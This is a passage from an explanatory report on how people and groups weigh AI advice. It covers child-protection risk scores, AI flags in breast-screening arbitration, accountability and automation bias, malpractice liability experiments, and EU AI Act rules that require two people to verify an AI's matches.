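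When teams saw the score may explain some of the difference. In the Colorado trial, someone looked up the score after reading out the allegation and before the team deliberated. In Douglas County, teams saw the score after they had formed a view and had little left to discuss. The puzzle teams in the earlier lab experiment also relied less on the chatbot when they had agreed on an answer first. But the two counties differed in other ways, including the workers' training, and no trial has randomly varied when a team sees the score.

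The Colorado trial may also have overestimated the benefit by chance. At the lower end of its margin of error, the score would have reduced injuries by only 6%. The Douglas County transcripts cannot settle this because they record decisions but not what happened to the children afterwards.

Evidence from a third county suggests that a score's effect on decisions can fade. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares morning sessions, when a technical quirk let screening teams see a score, with afternoon sessions, when they could not see it. The data cover about 130,000 cases from 2020 to 2023, each a person named in a report. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and put more of the remaining cases on a less intrusive track. They did not treat high-risk reports differently, and the effects weakened over time.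 Vaithianathan led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial and has an interest in such tools succeeding, which makes the small effects more credible.

Supervisors in Northampton County did move towards the score. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo ran a randomised trial with 4,752 children in which supervisors, not teams, saw a risk score next to the usual records. Supervisors with the score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and agencies later received fewer new reports of maltreatment. Comparing these supervisors with teams can't show whether discussion makes people rely on a score less, because the supervisors were making a different decision from the teams, about which cases needed closer scrutiny, and none of the trials randomly assigned the same decision to teams and individuals.

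### Radiologists discuss what the AI has flagged

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently and hold a consensus discussion, or arbitration, if either sees something suspicious. In breast screening, AI often acts as a reader, so its verdict can be the only reason the discussion takes place, whereas in child protection the score is one fact among many.

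*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which added an AI system as a third independent reader. A flag from either radiologist or the AI was enough to start a discussion. In a later paper in *Radiology*, Karin Dembrower and colleagues compared how the discussions handled flags from different sources. The table gives the results for 54,991 women, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

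| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist alone | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Discussions of the 1,886 mammograms that the AI alone had flagged led to 86 recalls, and 19 of those women had cancer. Discussions of the 1,858 that one radiologist alone had flagged led to 263 recalls, and nine of those women had cancer. The radiologists recalled women about three times as often when the flag came from a colleague, but found about half as many cancers. They also recalled most of the women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, although only 1 in 40 of them had cancer. They recalled fewer women when the AI and one radiologist had both flagged the mammogram,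 but 1 in 4 had cancer.

These figures suggest that radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight, but they cannot show how many cancers the discussions missed. Only recalled women had further tests, so nobody knew at the time how many of the other 1,800 women flagged by the AI alone had cancer. If the discussions had recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by the AI, as they did with those flagged by one radiologist, they would have recalled about 181 more. If those women had been as likely to have cancer as the 86 who were recalled, about 40 of them would have had it. But the radiologists presumably recalled the most suspicious cases, so the number of additional cancers could be far lower, perhaps even zero.

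The share of cancers among the AI's recalls could be high because the panel was strict. A panel that recalls only the clearest cases will find cancer in a large share of them, however many cancers it misses. The *Radiology* paper acknowledges that radiologists may have recalled fewer of these women because the signs were harder for people to see, not because they distrusted the AI. The team planned to count interval cancers, which appear between a negative screening and the next one.

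Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that invasive cancers were found in 13% of recalls from the AI alone and 3.07% of recalls from one radiologist alone. That is about 11 invasive cancers against 8, a much smaller gap than the 19 against 9 for all cancers. The rest had not spread beyond the place where they began, and some cancers of that kind never become dangerous.

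Radiologists in Aberdeen treated the AI's flags in almost the same way in their discussions. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), radiologists completed their normal double reading, including any arbitration, before they could see the AI's opinion. Two or three readers then reviewed the mammograms that only the AI had flagged. They recalled 55 of 1,345 women (4.1%), and 11 of the 55 had cancer.

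Four of these 11 women had already been through ordinary arbitration, where the panel had mistakenly decided not to recall them. The AI's flag led reviewers to reconsider. Reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the reviews. They recalled fewer than 1% of the women in those short reviews and about 17% of the women in reviews of one to two minutes. Reviewers probably looked longer because they had seen something suspicious, so this does not mean that longer reviews would have found more cancers.

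The most common reason for dismissing a flag, in 54% of cases, was that the mammogram looked much the same as the woman's previous one. Another 30% of dismissals were for marks that looked benign. As in Sweden, only follow-up can show how many of the 1,290 dismissed flags were correct.

### What follow-up reveals about overruled flags

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old mammograms from two London screening centres, with records of which women developed cancer over the following 39 months. After exclusions, the sample contained 45,602 women. The human arm used the decisions of the two radiologists who had originally read each mammogram. In the AI arm, an AI system made by Google replaced the second radiologist. Pairs drawn from 22 present-day readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases according to each centre's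 rules.

Warren and colleagues measured specificity (the share of women without cancer who are not recalled) and sensitivity (the share of women with cancer who are recalled). They counted cancers found later as well as those found at the time, which lowered every reader's sensitivity but let them test whether the AI could find cancers early. Before arbitration, a case counted as a recall if either reader had flagged it.

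| | Human arm, before → after arbitration | AI arm, before → after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.3% → 96.5% | 88.2% → 96.8% |
| Sensitivity for cancers found at that screening | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Sensitivity for cancers that appeared before the next screening | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Sensitivity for cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

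Arbitration cut false alarms, as intended, and spared about 3,900 healthy women in the AI arm an unnecessary recall. It also removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 of the 371 cancers that doctors found only later, compared with 51 in the human arm. After arbitration, 31 and 21 were still flagged. Final overall sensitivity was almost the same, at 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, and the difference could be due to chance.

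The arbiters overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. Of those cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 appeared before the next one and 52 were found at the next one. Arbitration lost about as many cancers found at the original screening with the AI (24) as without it (26), so the 13 are not a failing particular to the AI arm. The original panels had recalled all of these women, so the losses also show that two panels can disagree about the same mammogram.

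Expert radiologists had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women, so the researchers could check whether the AI had marked the right place.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In those 36 cases, the arbiters were right that the marked area was not the cancer, although the woman did have cancer. Tests after a recall might have found it anyway, or they might have concentrated on the marked area and missed it. An AI's accuracy per woman therefore overstates how much useful evidence it gives a panel. Tests can also miss a cancer when the mark is correct. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, a study of a Swiss programme, found that 13.5% of women with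 interval cancers had had further investigation at the previous screening, but doctors had not found the disease.

The Swiss study also shows that panels dismiss correct flags from radiologists. Radiologists had flagged something and held a consensus discussion for 26.1% of the women who later had interval cancers, compared with about 10% of women in ordinary screening. About half of those discussions ended without further investigation.

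The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 cancers, but they also correctly overruled 2,307 of its false alarms, about 25 for every cancer. The next table combines the study's counts and percentages to estimate how often the AI's flags ended in a recall, as a measure of how well the arbiters could tell cancers from false alarms.

| Women whom the AI flagged | Number | Share recalled in the end |
|---|---|---|
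| Cancer found at that screening | about 332 | 96% |
| Cancer found later | about 105 | 24% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 26% |

The arbiters were excellent at recognising the AI's correct flags when the original radiologists had also found the cancer. When those radiologists had not found it, the arbiters were no more likely to recall the woman than when the AI raised a false alarm. They therefore showed almost no discrimination, in the sense used earlier for individuals, on the cases where the AI could have added something. This was partly because the AI had marked the wrong place in about half of the later cancers it flagged, so the arbiters often had nothing convincing to look at.

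Another part of the explanation may be that readers could check the new images against earlier mammograms. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier images on file, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. The AI does not use earlier images, so readers who knew this and saw no change had a reason to discount the flag, as the reviewers in Aberdeen did. Over half of the 21 readers who answered a survey thought the AI was unreliable when earlier images existed. Most said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest option of five.

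Google staff took part in the study. The readers knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, so they may have been more or less cautious than they would be in a clinic. But both arms went through the same kind of arbitration, so any change in caution is more likely to have shifted both sets of results than to have made them similar.

### The work that arbitration adds

Replacing one of two radiologists with AI saves one reading per woman but can create more disagreements to discuss. In the London study, the AI halved the number of human readings, from 91,204 to 45,602, and raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase depended on which cases each centre already discussed. One centre had discussed only cases on which the two readers disagreed, and its arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. The other had discussed every case that either reader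 flagged, and its arbitrations rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125.

Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes as long as five single readings and reported time savings of 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. Applying that assumption to their counts gives a smaller saving, about a third at each centre. Across both centres, the saving would disappear only if each arbitration took as long as about 25 readings. Two people would still have to read the 8.7% of women's mammograms that the AI could not process, for instance because of breast implants.

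The total does not show how work shifts between readers and arbiters. In some centres, the professionals who read mammograms are not the ones who arbitrate them, so a programme could save its readers time and still run short of arbiters. Arbitration is also hard to do well, since 8,148 of the 8,732 cases the arbiters discussed turned out not to be cancer.

According to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*, Stockholm's screening service replaced one of the two radiologists reading each mammogram with AI in 2023. Afterwards, readers flagged more mammograms, but fewer women were recalled after discussion, and the programme found more cancers. This suggests that flagging more mammograms need not lead to more recalls, although the comparison is between two periods, so other changes could have contributed.

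### Showing the flag to one reader before the discussion

German screening sites have used an AI flag before the team discusses a case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to read mammograms with AI software. The radiologist first judged the mammogram without seeing whether the AI found it suspicious. If the radiologist considered it normal and the AI considered it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. If either of the two radiologists reading a mammogram considered it suspicious, it went to a consensus conference of at least those two and a head radiologist.

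Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them (48%). After the conferences, 541 of these women were called back, and 204 had breast cancer. About 1 in 4 alerts led to a recall and 1 in 11 to a cancer diagnosis. For mammograms that only the AI flagged in Sweden, the rates were about 1 in 22 and 1 in 100.

This does not show that people use AI advice better when they see it on their own. The German safety net responded only to the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms, while in Sweden 3.4% of women were flagged by the AI but by neither radiologist. The German alerts also did not show whether the other radiologist had independently flagged the same mammogram, so some of the 204 cancers would have reached a conference without the AI. But the radiologists did not dismiss the alerts casually, spending a median of 99 seconds on a mammogram with a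 safety-net alert and 16 seconds on one the AI had labelled normal.

Overall, Eisemann and colleagues reported that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the group without AI, with about the same recall rates. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed. The researchers adjusted for who read each mammogram and for the AI's rating of how suspicious it looked, which removes the most obvious sources of bias. Staff of Vara, which makes the software, worked on the study.

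The conferences also discussed 8,032 mammograms that the AI had labelled normal but a radiologist had found suspicious. These discussions led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 95 women recalled, compared with one for every 2.7 after accepted safety-net alerts. This large gap is between the AI's most confident warnings and its most confident normal labels, and it leaves out the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected. Only follow-up could show how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had a cancer that surfaced later.

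## How does being accountable change the use of AI advice?

A radiologist who dismisses an AI's alert may have to explain that choice if the patient later turns out to have cancer. Expecting to explain it can change how the radiologist treats the alert. A reviewer may ask whether the patient had cancer (the outcome) or whether the radiologist examined the marked area and had a sound reason for dismissing the alert (the process).

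Outcome accountability rewards being right, so it should push people to use the advice in the way that produces the fewest errors. With a very accurate AI, that means following it almost every time. But single outcomes are a rough guide to how well someone decided. If an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, a person who follows every recommendation will get 5 wrong, and a reviewer who looks only at those 5 cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI sensibly or carelessly.

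Process accountability should protect this person if the reviewer accepts the AI's record as a good reason. It should also lead people to look at more information before they decide. But people may set aside judgments they cannot put into words, or collect evidence mainly to show that they did.

### Answering for the outcome or for the process

Many psychologists have favoured process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review the experiments that emphasise its benefits and point out their blind spots. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people judged cases from several clues. Process accountability consistently improved judgments in simple tasks, where people could weigh each clue separately, but not in complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depended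 on the others. The paper's explanation is that having to justify a method helps people who are analysing a case step by step. If radiologists recognise many cancers by overall appearance, asking them to justify each step may help them less.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports a study of more than 1,000 forecasters. Those who were accountable for their results were more accurate than those who were accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Forecasters accountable for their methods shared knowledge more effectively, which made the people who observed them more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for their methods, and they shared knowledge more effectively than those accountable only for their results.

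The forecasters had no AI adviser, but their results suggest how each kind of accountability might affect people who do. Someone who regularly learns whether the AI was right could improve by answering for results. A panel whose members each know something different might gain more from having to explain their reasoning. But in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, neither kind had a detectable effect on people's moral judgments.

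### When accountability makes people check

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed psychological experiments and found that accountability could reduce bias, increase it or leave it unchanged. People thought most self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to answer to an audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy and the reasoning behind a decision, and had a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" have this effect.

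When people know what their audience thinks, they tend to adopt its view, which saves them the effort of weighing the case. When they learn only after deciding that they will be held accountable, they tend to look for arguments that support their decision. A doctor whose head of department is enthusiastic about a new AI system may therefore follow it more, and one who has already signed a diagnosis may defend it against the AI, in both cases without examining the AI's recommendation more carefully.

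*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested how accountability affects people's use of an automated aid. This experiment was separate from the same researchers' comparison of crews and individuals. Students did simulated flight tasks with an aid that sometimes missed problems and sometimes gave wrong instructions. Some students were not accountable to anyone. Others expected to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response times, or how well they kept a moving target in view.

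Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Having to justify speed or tracking did not have this benefit. Both errors were common in the crew experiment that *Automation* describes, which used the same simulator. Students there missed about 31% of the problems that the aid failed to flag and followed about 54% of its wrong instructions.

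People who are held accountable therefore seem to put their effort into whatever they expect to be asked about. If a hospital reviews its radiologists mainly on how many scans they read per hour, making them more accountable could leave them less time to question the AI.

Professionals responded differently. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes two accountability experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that telling the pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Airline pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable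 and to check.

Two smaller studies also found effects. In one, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. This fits the idea that accountability helps most when an aid is often wrong, though the sample was small.

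In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), 40 people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in their own and the partner's scores, but not detectably in how prepared they felt to justify their actions. Wilkins also notes that Lerner and Tetlock's conditions are hard to meet at work, where people usually know who will judge them and what that person wants.

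### Choosing what is easiest to defend

People who expect blame may choose the decision that is easiest to justify over the one that is most likely to be right. *Do the Right Thing* found signs of this among advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information.

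With AI advice, this kind of self-protection can lead to more reliance or to less. A person who disagrees with the AI can make two errors, overriding a right recommendation or following a wrong one. Let r be the probability that the AI is right when the two disagree, Bₒ the blame for wrongly overriding it and B_f the blame for wrongly following it. Following the AI brings less expected blame when

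r / (1 − r) > B_f / Bₒ

The left side is the odds that the AI is right. A person who wants to avoid blame will therefore override the AI whenever the penalty for wrongly following it exceeds the penalty for wrongly overriding it by a factor larger than those odds. In the running example, the person is right 70% of the time, and the odds are about 1.7 to 1 with the 80% accurate AI and 8 to 1 with the 95% accurate one. The table shows how many decisions such a person gets right if they treat all disagreements alike.

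| AI's accuracy | Which error draws more blame | Choice that minimises blame | Correct out of 100 | Correct with the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Wrongly overriding, 3 times as much | Follow | 55 | 70 |
| 80% | Wrongly following, twice as much | Override | 70 | 80 |
| 95% | Wrongly following, 5 times as much | Follow | 95 | 70 |
| 95% | Wrongly following, 10 times as much | Override | 70 | 95 |

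People may override an AI to avoid blame if they are blamed more for following wrong advice than for rejecting correct advice. As the AI becomes more accurate, this difference in blame must be larger to make overriding the safer choice, but each such override is also more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When the AI is inaccurate, blame for overriding it can make people follow advice that is worse than their own judgment.

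A reviewer should blame a clinician more for missing a cancer than for recalling a healthy woman, because missing a cancer does more harm. Accountability distorts decisions when the blame for different errors is out of proportion to the harm they do. Child protection workers may face this problem, because a child's death after a decision not to investigate can become a public scandal, while a needless investigation seldom attracts attention.

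### What mock jurors blame radiologists for

Experiments on legal liability show which error people are likely to blame someone for. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 members of the American public read about two lawsuits against radiologists. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), one radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read a version of the cases without AI or one of four versions with it.

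Participants were most likely to hold the radiologist liable for missing an abnormality that the AI had found. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells radiology AI software, reports that 72.9% did so. Participants were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the AI had missed the abnormality too, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The Brown researchers warned that a radiologist who ignores a correct AI could be worse off than one who misses the same abnormality without AI.

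This gives radiologists a reason to follow every alert, which could produce many unnecessary recalls. The experiment covered only missed abnormalities, not how much jurors would blame a radiologist who followed a false alarm. A patient who has an unnecessary scan is probably less likely to sue than one whose cancer went untreated, and that alone makes following an alert safer for the radiologist.

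Jurors judged radiologists less harshly when they learned how often the AI made errors. The error rate can explain why a radiologist would dismiss an alert. In the London screening study, about 88% of the women the AI flagged had no cancer. A juror who hears only that the software found the tumour would not know this.

The same team later used the same hypothetical case but varied how the radiologist worked with the AI. Participants saw the radiologist as less liable if the radiologist had read the scan twice. A second reading is visible evidence of care, so this result suggests that jurors judge the process as well as the outcome. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk by adding a second reading, even one that caught nothing. AJMC (2026) notes that the study may not predict real verdicts, and that nobody yet knows whether a second reading reduces liability when the AI also misses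 the abnormality.

Treatment decisions show a similar pattern. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults read about a physician whose decision harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, accepting the advice reduced the physician's liability. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce liability. Legal scholars had expected physicians to face a greater risk of liability for following nonstandard recommendations, so the result removes one reason to ignore them.

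These participants all read a short summary and gave their own opinion. Real jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses and then deliberate, which may change how they treat the AI's verdict. In some countries, judges rely on court-appointed experts, and American evidence left open whether those systems would treat physicians the same way. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a cross-national randomised trial, reported in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

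Doctors also may not know what jurors think. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, which is hard to reconcile with a general fear of dismissing its alerts. But these radiologists did not work under American malpractice law, and the liability experiments did not measure doctors' behaviour.

### Blame for failures that people could not control

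Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the people closest to an automated system can take the blame for failures they had little control over. Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. By taking the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes, though the automation had left them with little practice for this. Another case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light misled operators about whether a valve had closed.

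A critic could reply that these operators did make mistakes, and that people who never have to answer for a system's failures have less reason to check it. Elish's cases are also well-known disasters, so they can show that misplaced blame happens but not how often. The mock jurors blamed the radiologist more when the AI had given a correct warning than when it had given no warning, which is roughly what we would expect if they cared whether the radiologist had a chance to avoid the error.

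*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) also supports the concern that people may be blamed for outcomes they don't control. It concludes that when a system is far more capable than its users, the users may correctly feel that they contribute little. Outside observers, such as managers, may overestimate that contribution and blame users for bad outcomes after they rightly trusted the system. The paper also warns that users may intervene more than necessary, which makes results worse.

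The paper suggests showing users and observers how well the person and the AI each perform, so they can judge how much the person could have contributed. This resembles giving jurors the AI's error rate.

The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of malpractice, warns that doctors can bear full liability under current British law for harm caused by an AI error, the news site Arab48 reported in June 2026. Such errors include missing a lung tumour or wrongly increasing a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The society wants the government to classify AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that developers would share the liability. It has an interest in limiting claims against its members, but shared liability would also give developers more reason to prevent errors that a doctor has little chance of catching.

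### Handing the decision to the AI

People may also use an AI to feel less responsible. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied this at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with more than 5,600 participants. Each chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net that would protect one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Half could instead delegate the decision to an AI, and the other half to another participant, whose own choice would then count. The researchers paid out one donation in ten.

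In the first experiment, with 800 participants, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In the second, which used samples chosen to represent the German and American populations, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person. Both results contradict the usual finding that people don't want machines to make moral decisions. That finding comes mostly from asking people to judge imagined cases, while these participants had to make the decision themselves.

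Hüholt and Szech argue that people delegated partly to shift responsibility. In the second experiment, some participants made a hypothetical decision, which carries less responsibility. When the donation was real, participants delegated to the AI more often (29.7% against 25.9%) and to a person less often (15.9% against 20.7%). People who delegated also rated their responsibility and moral duty 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale, and a further 0.24 points lower if they had delegated to the AI.

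Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its ability to make such decisions higher when the donation was real (2.81 versus 2.63 out of 5). Those who could delegate only to a person gave the AI the same rating whether or not the donation was real. The researchers conclude that people raised their opinion of the AI to justify handing over a decision that mattered. The difference is small, though, and a real decision may also have led people to think harder about what an AI could do.

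The reasons people gave in the first experiment partly contradict this explanation. Of the 68 participants who delegated to the AI, 44% (about 30) said it would make a better decision and 19% (about 13) said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, 4% (one) said the person would make a better decision and 44% (about 12) said they wanted to hand over responsibility. The number who wanted to hand over responsibility was therefore about the same in both groups, and more people delegated to the AI mainly because more of them thought it would decide better.

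Hüholt and Szech could answer that this belief was itself an excuse. The AI was a neural network trained on other participants' choices, so it had no special moral insight. But participants did not know this, so someone could sincerely have expected it to weigh the charities' effectiveness better than a random stranger.

The lower responsibility ratings don't settle the matter either, because people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. The participants were also anonymous and did not have to explain themselves, so the experiments tested felt responsibility more than accountability to others. Delegating to a machine does seem to soften other people's judgments too. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2021 study by Feier and colleagues in which people punished decision-makers less for a bad outcome when the decision had been delegated to a machine rather than a person.

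They also cite Dong and Bocian (2024), who found that people assign more responsibility to an AI for their own misdeeds than for other people's. If a doctor and an AI make an error together, the doctor and a hospital reviewer could therefore honestly disagree about how much of it was the doctor's fault.

### How discussion changes accountability

Discussing a case makes group members explain their reasons to well-informed colleagues who may disagree. If members don't already know what the others want to hear, these conditions are close to those under which Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking. If a senior doctor opens the meeting by endorsing the AI's verdict, it is easiest for everyone else to agree. Members who have already announced a decision may spend the meeting defending it.

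A written record can extend the same pressure beyond the meeting. If a panel writes "dismissed AI flag because the area looks unchanged since the previous scan" instead of "panel agreed no recall", a later reviewer can check the reason. Recording the reason also helps the hospital learn whether unchanged appearance is a good basis for dismissing a flag.

Discussion can also leave each member with too little responsibility to bother checking the AI's advice. Sharing the regret makes a bad result easier to bear, but it also makes the prospect of one less worrying beforehand. In the earlier example, the AI is right 85% of the time, and a $5 check saves an average of $9 for someone who bears the whole loss from an error. If a panel of three splits that loss equally, each member saves only $3 by checking, which is less than the check costs, so each will skip it. Unlike in social loafing, a member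 would skip the check even knowing that nobody else had done it.

If each member had to record a separate verdict under their own name before the meeting, and answer for it in full, the gain from checking would be $9 again. The panel would still benefit from discussion, and members could change their minds as long as they recorded why.

Telling two people that they are responsible is not enough, judging by the flight crews who did no better than individuals. *Automation* reports that the researchers had told both crew members they were responsible for monitoring the system. But the co-pilots also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties and were more pressing than the monitoring.

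In another experiment in the same report, 39 students rated how far the automated aid allowed them to "off-load responsibility". Those who gave higher ratings tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and miss more of the problems it failed to flag (0.44). They gave the ratings after the task, so some may have been explaining behaviour that had other causes.

### Rules that require people to verify the AI

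Some laws require people to check AI output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, with a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. EU or national lawmakers can also waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. Authorities have strong reasons to use biometric identification in these areas, so the waiver could exempt many of the most important cases.

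The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date for biometric systems is 2 December 2027, so nobody can yet measure the rule's effect in practice.

The word "separately" matters because a second person who just follows the first adds no protection. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If they judge independently and both must confirm a match, 4% of false matches and 81% of true ones get through. If the second person signs whatever the first decided, the figures are 20% and 90%, the same as with a single check. The Act's explanatory text allows the system to record the two verifications automatically in its logs, but a record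 that two people pressed a button doesn't establish that both compared the faces.

Laboratory evidence suggests that a duty to verify may not change behaviour by itself. In the crew experiment, the researchers told some students they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. The gauges were always accurate, and students knew this. Students told they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the aid's 6 wrong instructions, and those told they must followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no detectable difference either.

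*Check the box!* reports a similar result for hiring, where people selected job applicants with the help of an AI-based system. Telling them that they were responsible for the decision did not make them check the system's output more thoroughly, but telling them about its possible errors did. In the crew experiment, the training about automation bias lowered the average to 2.59 wrong instructions, significantly below either of the other groups. Knowing how a system can fail seems to affect people's checking more than being reminded of their responsibility.

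Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. But even the students who had learned about that tendency followed 43% of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

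## Is human discussion still worth having when the AI is more accurate than the people?

Rules that require people to verify an AI's output assume that adding people improves the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that can test this assumption. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. Together, the experiments gave 370 comparisons.

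On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary). But they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. When the people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat the people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

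In one of the pooled studies, people identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%, better than either alone. In the same study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

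Habit could explain some of the losses without any difference in that skill. At the low acceptance rates Berger and colleagues measured, the 70% accurate person in the earlier example ended up five points below the 80% accurate AI. An 80% accurate person with the same habits would still score 80% after consulting a 70% accurate AI. Both people mostly keep their own answers, which works well only for the one who is more accurate than the AI. Habit does not explain why people and AI together were more accurate than either alone on the birds.

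In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results are mainly about how people use AI advice. The losses were in tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27). Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could be due to chance (+0.19). Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no detectable difference.

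In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone turned to generative AI and had AI agents find the papers and extract the results. The October 2026 run covered 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI again beat people alone (by 0.53) and again fell short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (by 0.35). The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments and drops to 0.20 without eight outliers, so it is weak evidence that the losses have grown. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways.

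Some human-AI teams outperform both the person and the AI. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and a language model worked on stock orders with the help of a conventional ordering algorithm. Together, the person and the model scored about 10% higher than the better of the two did without the other.

### Separate judgments and a tie-breaker

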